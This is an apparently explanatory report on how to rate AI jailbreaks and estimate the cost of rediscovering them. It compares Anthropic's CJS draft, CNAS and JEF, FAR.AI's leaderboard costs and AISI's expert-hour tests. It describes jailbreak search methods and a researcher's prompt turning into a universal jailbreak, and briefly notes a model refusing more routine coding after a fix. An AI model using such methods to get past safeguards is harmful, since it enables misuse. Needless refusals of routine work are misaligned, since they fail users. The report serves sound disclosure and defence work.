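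Part of the disagreement arises because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this over-blocking the "safety margin". A prompt that gets only into the margin has technically bypassed the safeguards, but it unlocks nothing Anthropic really wanted to stop. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in that category. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes serious jailbreaks harder to find but produces more minor ones, and an outsider who hears only that "the safeguards were bypassed" can't tell which kind was found.

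Anthropic also argued more broadly that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a model's recall over one of them would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a legal process based on technical facts.

Katie Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. Anthropic had shown her the report privately. According to her account for Luta Security, the Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an explicit security review but did ordinary repair work, which the researchers turned by hand, over several steps, into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, who spend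 their days finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Colleagues who had not read it joined her in an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. Their signatures show how much security professionals valued the model, but they are not evidence of what the report contained. She also predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She was half right. Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely, but this made the model refuse more often during routine coding.

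This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic or Moussouris drew. The test code contained known and planted flaws that weak models could also handle, so the test cannot show whether the technique unlocks abilities that only the strongest model has. That would require trying it on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The report therefore demonstrated no gain for attackers, though the same technique might have given them one on a harder target. A finder can avoid this problem by including at least one task that weaker models fail, if that can be done safely.

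### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed much of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Developers did not know which findings to handle first, and governments did not know when to step in. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. These partners included Amazon, whose researchers had written the disputed report.

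Under the draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
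| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. It concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models, so the two scores can differ. For example, a jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization if it takes an expert prompter a week to get working but then yields attacks that few human hackers could write. The assessor lowers the capability gain if the output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the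 expertise to pick out the three.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores suits this scale because, if each point on any axis multiplies the danger, adding points multiplies the dangers together, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers.

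That reading also explains why the draft needs a special rule for zero. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing is harmless however public, broad and easy it is, but adding up its scores could still give it a high total. So if capability gain scores zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

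An assessor can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced a single output that is dangerous in itself, no fix is in prospect, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones. It is unclear from the draft whether these reasons can raise the level of a finding that has already stopped at zero. Two jailbreaks that are each useless alone might be dangerous together, but an assessor who applied the zero rule strictly would file both as informational.

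### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely. The draft has three hypothetical scenarios in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw, two set in December 2021 and one in the present.

In the 2021 versions, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and the assessor goes on to the other axes. In the present-day version, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0, even though the model does exactly the same thing.

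The rules can be applied to an especially discreet case, in which the technique works on this flaw alone and a trusted finder reports it in confidence:

| Axis | December 2021 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Above 0, to a maximum of 4 | 0 |
| Breadth of capability gain | 0, since it works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the prompting skill needed | Not scored |
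| Discoverability | 0, since a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Not scored |
| Level | Set by the total, and open to being raised | CJS-0 |

The flaw sent security teams around the world into emergency work, but its total score is well below the maximum because two of the four axes are at zero even in 2021. The floor rule makes up for this, since any sensible assessor would raise the level for an output this dangerous.

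A rating goes out of date because it compares the prompt with the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that was serious in June may give attackers nothing new by December if a free model with the same abilities has come out. A finder should date the rating and list the tools and models used in the comparison. Repeating the comparison later will show whether the prompt is still worth keeping secret.

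The choice of comparison matters at least as much as the date. Anthropic's first statement specified that other models could find the flaws *without* a bypass, which is the right test. If one jailbreak got the same dangerous help from three companies' models, and each company compared its own jailbroken model with the other two jailbroken models, all three would record no capability gain and none would treat the jailbreak as urgent.

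### Whether secrecy makes a jailbreak less serious

Under the discoverability axis, a finding counts as less severe if the finder keeps it quiet. Discoverability is a reasonable measure of how urgent the problem is today. A company with two equally powerful jailbreaks, one on a public forum and one in a confidential email, should start with the one on the forum.

A severity score that includes discoverability is a poor guide to whether the finder should keep the prompt secret, because secrecy itself lowers the score. The lower score then makes secrecy look less necessary, but if the finder publishes the prompt, the score rises. The finder needs to know how bad things would be after publication, so the assessor has to score discoverability as if the prompt were already public.

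The axis also gives companies and finders bad incentives. If a finder keeps a prompt private, it gets a lower rating and perhaps a slower response, and the finder can raise the rating fastest by posting the prompt online. Software researchers who had lost patience with vendors reasoned the same way in the 1990s.

The attack on PHP before the leak showed that a confidential report doesn't mean nobody else has the technique. Yet as Anthropic words the rule, a technique can score zero because it took months of specialist work, because a trusted reporter kept it confidential, or both. A jailbreak that any hobbyist could find in an afternoon might score zero because the first one to find it reported it privately. The same jailbreak would also qualify for the full score, because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public.

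A simple fix would be to give each prompt two ratings, one for the situation now and one for the day after publication. The difference between them roughly measures how much risk secrecy prevents. If both are low, the finder need not worry about what to withhold. If the current rating is low and the other is critical, the prompt needs to be kept secret and the developer needs to act quickly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's proposal, already works a little like this. Its base score covers the lasting features of a flaw, and a separate group of measures covers things that change, such as whether exploit code is in circulation.

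### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

A week before the draft appeared, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own, intended for the US government:

- **Universality** is the range of requests on which the jailbreak works: one prompt, many in a single field, or many across several fields.
- **Depth** is how long it keeps working: for one question and answer, for a longer conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
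- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the material is, from things already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Unlocks corresponds closely to capability gain. Universality is wider than breadth on Anthropic's scale, CJS, which covers only hacking. A prompt that also drew out help with biological weapons would not score higher on CJS for doing so. Diffusion resembles discoverability and has the same problem with secrecy, because a jailbreak known to one sophisticated team ranks lowest.

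CJS has no counterpart to depth, and it ought to have one. A real break-in takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is of limited use. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 records that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since a technique can work through a long task and still cover few kinds of request. An assessor using only CJS would have no obvious place to record the extension.

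CNAS would have officials match the response to an overall assessment across its axes, without numerical scores. The options range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June, the Commerce Department went almost directly to the most drastic option over a finding that looks modest on most of the axes. The material was available elsewhere, few people had the report, and even the critics who took the finding seriously had little evidence that the jailbreak worked widely.

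Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, need a number in order to sort submissions. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a formula that one of them uses, called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, or JEF:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of AI vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models it affects, R is the share of forbidden subjects to which someone can adapt it, and F is fidelity, or how much of the prohibited content the model produces. The jailbreak in 0DIN's worked example affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95 out of 10.

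A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject but affects only one of those ten models would score 6.65, because V is 0.2, M is 0.1, and R and F are both 1. JEF would therefore rank a complete failure of one model slightly below a partial failure of several. That ranking is defensible for a programme meant to warn many vendors at once, but it would be misleading if the one model were much more capable than the rest, as Mythos 5 was.

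Unlike CJS, JEF covers biology. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a March extension to illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. A separate module scores the fidelity of the answer in each area from 0 to 100. The formula has no term for how much harm the content could do, so a jailbreak that reproduces a copyrighted novel can score as high as one that yields help with a pathogen.

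Anyone rating a biological jailbreak therefore has to judge the harm separately. Anthropic's idea of capability gain still applies, but its emphasis on experts fits less well. The draft's criterion is output that is useful to specialists "and not only novices". In biology, novices are a large part of the worry, because language models can already bring people with little training up to expert level on some computer-based tasks. A rating based only on what a professional virologist gains would leave out the help that novices get.

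| Scale | Fields covered | How the parts combine | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS, from Anthropic | Hacking | Scores add up to a level, which an assessor may raise | Mainly the developer |
| CNAS | Any | Officials weigh four axes | The US government |
| JEF, from 0DIN | Several, including biology and copyright | Weighted sum out of 10 | Anyone with the formula |

### Whether jailbroken answers still work

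A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the loss is usually large, ratings based on the number of successful bypasses exaggerate the danger.

Errors in jailbroken answers can be easy to miss. A model might name the right materials but get the proportions wrong, and a grader who checked only whether the answer covered every part of the question would mark it complete. JEF's fidelity score has this weakness because it measures how much prohibited content appears, so a confident, detailed answer could score well even if it were useless.

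How much errors in the model's answers matter depends on the field. An attacker can run a piece of code, see it fail and ask the model to correct it, so a few mistakes only slow the attacker down. Someone following a laboratory procedure may learn of an error weeks later, or never find out which step was wrong. The same error rate would therefore make a biological jailbreak much less dangerous but reduce the danger of a hacking jailbreak by less.

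The events of 2026 give only weak evidence on the size of the tax. Fable 5 produced a usable exploit demonstration in Amazon's tests, but so did far weaker models, so the task was too easy to reveal any loss of capability. The UK institute's extension of its jailbreak to long agent tasks is more informative, because mistakes build up over many steps and a badly damaged model would have trouble finishing. But CNAS's account doesn't include success rates for the same tasks with and without the jailbreak, which are needed to measure the loss.

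Anthropic is unusually well placed to measure the jailbreak tax, which is the drop in a model's performance when it answers through a jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so the company could give both the same hard tasks, using the jailbreak on Fable 5 and asking Mythos 5 directly. Most of the difference in results would be the tax. An outside finder can do something similar with harmless problems of comparable difficulty, asking each one plainly and then inside the jailbreak. If the model solves 80 out of 100 plainly and 75 inside the jailbreak, the tax is small. If it solves only 20 inside the jailbreak, the jailbreak is much less useful than a count of bypassed refusals would suggest.

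Until someone publishes such comparisons for current models, finders would do better to rate the output they actually obtained than to assume a discount.

### Developers grading their own failures

A developer has reasons to rate a jailbreak low, because a high rating brings bad publicity, urgent work and possibly a government order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest severity and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding. The rating also affects how the developer responds. Anthropic plans to start temporary countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to respond to others in proportion to their severity.

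The Fable 5 case shows how much a severity rating can depend on the company's own account. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models, chose which models to include, and then drafted a scale that would rate a result like its own CJS-0. This doesn't make the result wrong, and Moussouris reached a similar view from reading the report, though she did so at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is about the safeguards in general and doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was.

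The floor rule gives outsiders some protection, since a developer cannot calculate a high level and then lower it. But developers have most of their discretion earlier, when they score capability gain. A score of zero on this first axis ends the process, and the score depends on which tools the developer picks for comparison and how hard it tries with them. Outsiders should check this score first. An independent tester could rerun the comparison under a confidentiality agreement and publish the result without the prompt.

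CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency judge how serious a prompt is. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They could see more than any single company, but their ratings might be no more neutral, because the government that issued the June order would be judging whether such orders were justified.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring systems, as some do, and prefers an independent standards body. It favours OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, which has reached version 0.8 of an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The system also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and acknowledges the bias. Its founders also include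 representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a move to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

An independent owner would not prevent people from misusing the scores. For years US federal agencies set patching deadlines by CVSS scores, which measure how bad a flaw could be in theory but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances. Jailbreak scores could be misused in the same way. A technique might work equally well on a shop's customer-service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's servers, and only somebody who knows where the model is deployed can tell how much damage would follow.

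Finders are not neutral graders either, because a higher rating brings them more attention and, where there is a bounty, often more money. But unlike the developer, they can write down their tests and their own rating before they report the prompt, which makes it harder for anyone to redefine the problem afterwards.

In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for new models that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A scale from the Forum can save finders from translating between companies' ratings, but it cannot resolve the complaint about self-grading, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models people are jailbreaking.

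## Estimating how cheaply the prompt can be found again

A severity rating describes what an attacker could do with a prompt, but the value of keeping the prompt secret also depends on how easily others could rediscover it. The finder therefore also needs to estimate how much time, money and skill it would take a stranger to reach the same result from public information, including any description the finder has published.

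### The same text or the same job

Even if the finder's prompt is 150 words long and nobody else is likely to write it word for word, somebody may well write a completely different prompt that gets the same answers from the same model. An attacker could use either.

Someone can rediscover a withheld prompt by finding the same text or by writing a substitute that draws out the same capability, and the second matters far more for secrecy. If a moderately skilled stranger can write a substitute in an afternoon, withholding the prompt delays that stranger only by an afternoon. It also stops people who could copy a prompt but not write one, at least until somebody posts a substitute. If a substitute would take specialists several months, withholding the prompt prevents almost everyone from using the capability for that long, and the developer can use the time to repair the safeguards.

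The substitute doesn't have to work on the same model either. A person who wants help writing malware can switch between companies' models in minutes. The finder should therefore look for the easiest way to get equally good help from any model. A jailbreak of a heavily defended model is worth keeping secret if that model can do things its poorly defended rivals can't, but secrecy achieves much less if they can.

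### How often people find the same software flaw

Security researchers have measured how often two people find the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that vendors didn't know about. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied records of more than 4,300 flaws, many in web browsers and Android phones, and concluded that two or more people independently find 15 to 20% of flaws within a year.

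The estimates differ partly because the teams used different data. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection with public disclosures, so they would have missed anyone who found a flaw and didn't disclose it. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching for flaws at the same time.

Neither figure carries over to prompts. A software flaw sits in particular lines of code, so it is clear when two people have reported the same one, and one patch deals with both reports. Neither study counted attackers who missed the flaw but found another way into the same computer. Those attackers are more like someone who writes a substitute prompt, and counting them would raise the rates, perhaps by a lot. Project Zero similarly argued that anyone able to build on its reports could have found another flaw just as useful.

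Both studies also predate the use of language models to search code. The three reports of the same PHP flaw within two weeks in August 2026 suggest that AI tools are leading different teams to the same flaws. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and people are more likely to mention a coincidence than its absence.

### FAR.AI's search for working prompts

The most thorough measurement for prompts comes from FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, most from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few of their own. They adapted the published prompts instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording.

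A program then combined the techniques into complete prompts. Its rules allow more than 100 million different prompts. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

To test the prompts, the team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever the person's stated purpose. The other half were less technical and openly harmful. Trying all 1,500 prompts on every request would have meant more than two million exchanges across four models, so the team eliminated weak prompts early:

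| Stage | Requests in each field | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, or 75%, to count as a universal jailbreak |

The team applied these thresholds separately for each model and field, so a prompt could fail on explosives and still go forward on hacking.

Three automated graders checked whether the model had complied, whether the answer addressed the request, and whether it contained enough of the harmful material. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks. Measured against human labels for 600 answers, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. The final counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

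The results for the four main models, from tests in late June and mid-July 2026, were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

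These counts include every prompt that was universal in at least one field. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's prompts and 6.3% of the random prompts qualified. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

Experience mostly saved the tester time, by ruling out techniques that add nothing. On each model, the tester's prompts and the random prompts nearly always did best in the same fields (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An attacker without that experience could learn much of it by running the random search and noting which techniques the successful prompts share.

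Biology was an exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. The tester found none on Grok 4.5 either, although the tester's prompts had produced ten on the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless describes $58 as enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". That goes further than the technical results, in which $58 is the estimated cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field.

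### From hits to dollars

The simplest estimate divides the number of tries by the number of hits. With 63 hits in 1,000 tries, an attacker who picks prompts at random needs about 16 tries per hit. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure is about 56.

Some prompts may work even if none in the sample did. If 0.3% of prompts worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working prompt about one time in twenty. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* trials with no successes. Up to one prompt in 333 might therefore work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

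These rates show that keeping a single prompt secret gives little protection, because an attacker can use any prompt that works. If 6.3% of 100 million possible prompts work on Grok 4.5, there are more than six million working prompts. Even a rate of 0.3% would give 300,000. These figures are rough because the team spread its sample evenly over the 23 main techniques, not over all the combinations.

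Timm and colleagues get from these rates to dollars by imagining an attacker on a budget. The attacker takes prompts in random order and tries each on eight requests. If fewer than half succeed, the attacker drops the prompt. Otherwise the attacker tests it on 95 more, and stops at the first prompt that proves reliable. With simpler symbols than theirs, the formula is:

Cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

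Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that a prompt passes the eight-request screen. The bracket gives the average number of attempts per prompt. The total of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation and is enough to distinguish a prompt that works 85% of the time from one that only just reaches 75%, with a 5% chance of accepting a bad prompt and a 20% chance of missing a good one.

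*N* is the number of prompts in the pool, and *W* is the number the attacker would expect to pass both tests. Dividing *N* by *W* gives the number of prompts the attacker has to work through. The researchers mark down prompts with middling success rates, then add up each prompt's chance of passing to get *W*.

*R* corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working prompts might be ten separate ideas or ten versions of one idea, and an attacker who comes across ideas at random would find a working one sooner if there are ten. The researchers measure the overlap between two prompts by how many techniques they share. *R* is 1 if the successful prompts are all distinct, and it rises as they become more alike. *R* is also useful to a developer, because a single fix may block ten versions of one idea but probably won't block ten different ideas.

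As an illustration, take a price of 10 cents per attempt, a fifth of prompts passing the screen, one success in 16, and no duplicates. The attacker spends an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts on each prompt and works through 16 prompts, at a total cost of about $43. (Only the 16 is a real result. The other inputs are invented.)

When no prompt works, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost, so the researchers use the rule of three and set *W* to 3. This gives $14,200, which they round down to "over $14,000". Because the formula divides *N* by 3, the figure rises with the number of prompts they tried, and ten thousand failures would have given a minimum about ten times as high. The same $14,200 appears for every combination of model and field with no hits, including Grok 4.5 on biology. The figure is better read as the point where FAR.AI stopped looking than as the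 cost of breaking Fable 5.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker searches. If the attacker fully tests every prompt without screening, the median cost across the five fields is $925 for Grok 4.5 and about $3,300 for Gemini. Screening each prompt on three requests reduces these to $122 and $285. The models rank in the same order under every setting the team tried. FAR.AI's figures are also inconsistent for a hacking jailbreak on Grok 4.5, which costs $24 in the announcement but $206 in the technical appendix's table. Both sums are small, but the discrepancy is another reason to trust the ranking more than the amounts.

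The estimate is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the adapted techniques, the tested requests and the automated graders. Building the toolkit took skilled people a good deal of work, and the $58 doesn't include their wages. FAR.AI warns that the figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find and is not a market price. On the other hand, few attackers need a prompt that works on three-quarters of 72 varied requests. Someone with one plan needs answers to perhaps a dozen related questions and can stop much sooner.

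The study also leaves out adaptive attacks, which change each attempt in response to the model's last answer. Gleave explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that FAR.AI deliberately did not set the hardest possible test. Software can now run adaptive attacks automatically, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 that one such technique produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

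FAR.AI tested only chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, so the results don't show whether these prompts would keep working throughout a long hacking task. The team also didn't check that the harmful answers were correct. It cites research from 2026 in which the jailbreak tax disappeared as models became more capable. If that holds, an attacker loses little answer quality by using a cheap substitute prompt.

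### Hours of expert work

AISI measures the difficulty of a jailbreak by how long its specialists take to find it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, though the time required varied widely. They jailbroke two leading models, released six months apart, into answering requests about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes because a publicly known jailbreak worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new one.

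Those two models differ in how easily someone could find a substitute for a secret prompt. Any secret prompt for the first model would have had a public substitute, so hiding it would have achieved almost nothing. Professionals needed a working day to find a substitute for the second, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary widely with the kind of harm. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Between companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes improved resistance to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, and much less to the models getting smarter. AISI's comparison of models supports this, since a model's score on a standard test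 of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

More recent tests concern hacking. According to CNAS, AISI needed less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AISI reports that its team took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI was still working on this when Fable 5 came out.

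| Model | Field | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal, using a public jailbreak |
| Later of the two | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal, using a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Under 6 hours | Universal |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | A few hours, then about 2 days | Single answers, then parts of longer tasks |

The table is not a ranking. AISI warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 does not measure that model's relative strength and cannot be compared with its tests of other models, because the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short period. The hours also exclude the years team members spent developing their skills. A newcomer would have to acquire those skills or hire someone who has them.

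Even so, these times are short compared with the months a careful finder might want to keep a prompt secret. At $300 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $2,100, which a criminal group could afford. The difficulty for most attackers is finding a skilled person willing to help.

For the newest models, developers have published refusal rates but not the hours needed to find a working prompt. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but we can't tell from it how long a determined team would take to find a prompt that still works, or whether one such prompt would unlock many requests.

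### What public challenges found

Companies also invite large numbers of people to attack their safeguards. CNAS notes that by January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for an Anthropic defence after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

For Fable 5, Anthropic ran two competitions with the security company Gray Swan. In the public one, people attacked similar safeguards on the older Claude Opus 4.8. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two people completed any task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones, and both solutions had to be tailored to the question.

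In the private competition, approved participants attacked Fable 5 itself. None of their 2,000 submissions worked. A bounty paid only for success gives participants little reason to continue when nobody succeeds, so Anthropic switched to paying them by the hour.

The challenges seem to contradict AISI, which got answers out of Fable 5 within a few hours. Part of the explanation is that AISI's first success was with single questions, while the challenges required the model to complete a hacking task. The participants also faced restrictions that a real attacker might not. They couldn't automate their attempts through Anthropic's programming interface or go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

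An hour in a public challenge also counts for less than an hour of a specialist's time. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many people were trying variations on familiar ideas. Such a result is good evidence that casual attackers will fail, but weaker evidence that a small team would fail after spending a week on one approach.

The results from Anthropic's paid testers fall somewhere in between. One company tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single harmful requests about hacking, and none worked. Another, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt a method that had worked against an earlier version of the safeguards. With the adapted method, it got Opus 4.8, protected by the launch version, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

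Anthropic similarly expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A finder who has broken them could take that as Anthropic's estimate of how soon another expert team might do the same.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When FAR.AI tried its 1,500 prompts on the same model about two months later, it found no universal jailbreak in any field. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards in the meantime, but the results would probably have differed anyway, because AISI's specialists can study a refusal and try something else, whereas FAR.AI fixed its prompts in advance.

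Tests also count success differently. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covered 7,826 harmful requests and found that its strongest adaptive attack broke Opus 4.8 on roughly 11% of them. Attacks that only disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. The two results are compatible because an attack that writes a new prompt for each request could succeed on 11 out of 100 requests even if none of those prompts worked on a second request. Universal prompts are therefore much rarer than one would guess from the 11% rate.

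A stricter panel of judges can also lower a model's failure rate without any change to the model. The Italian study first counted an answer as harmful if two of three AI judges agreed that it was. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Claude Fable 5.1 and required four of five judges to agree.

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave different results depending on which parts of the system they covered. The model refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's figure appears to measure the model's trained refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the product as customers use it, with OpenAI's classifiers in place. OpenAI may also have filled its tests with jailbreaks it already knew worked.

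Some companies block harmful requests much better in one field than in another. FAR.AI sent its harmful requests to each model without any jailbreak and counted how many the company's systems blocked before the model could answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's systems blocked at least 97% of the biology requests but none of the hacking requests, while Fable 5's systems blocked every request in every field. A test of Gemini that covered only biology would make the model look far safer than it is.

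### A finder's own estimate

Few finders can try 1,500 prompts on four models, but a smaller search is still useful if the finder doesn't draw too strong a conclusion from it. If 50 random attempts all fail, the rule of three shows only that the success rate is probably below 6%, which is close to Grok 4.5's rate of 6.3%. One success in 40 attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 13%.

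The finder can start by trying public jailbreaks on the same model and on others that give equally good help. If one of them draws out the same help, a substitute is already public and the finder can stop there. If none does, a colleague who knows the goal but hasn't seen the prompt can look for another way and record the hours it takes. The finder's own hours are a less reliable guide, since they may reflect a lucky guess or include weeks spent on ideas that a second person would skip.

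These searches will give different costs, and the lowest matters most because an attacker needs only one way to find the prompt. Even the lowest is probably an overestimate, since someone the finder doesn't know may have a cheaper method.

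## Reporting the prompt to the developers affected

After rating a prompt and estimating how soon someone else will write a substitute, the finder has to report the prompt to the people who can block it. A software flaw usually requires one report to one vendor. A prompt that works on several companies' models requires a report to each company, and many of them have no procedure for receiving one.

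### A research prompt that became a jailbreak

In August 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was working at MATS, an AI safety research programme, on software that monitors AI agents for hidden misbehaviour. Training this software requires realistic examples of such misbehaviour, so he wrote a prompt that made language models generate them. He intended to publish the prompt with the rest of his code.

On 9 September he began to wonder whether somebody could misuse it. He pasted it into a chat window, made small changes, and within two or three hours had a template that reliably made one model answer any harmful question he put into it. After about three days he had confirmed that the same template worked, unchanged, on three of the four leading models of the time.

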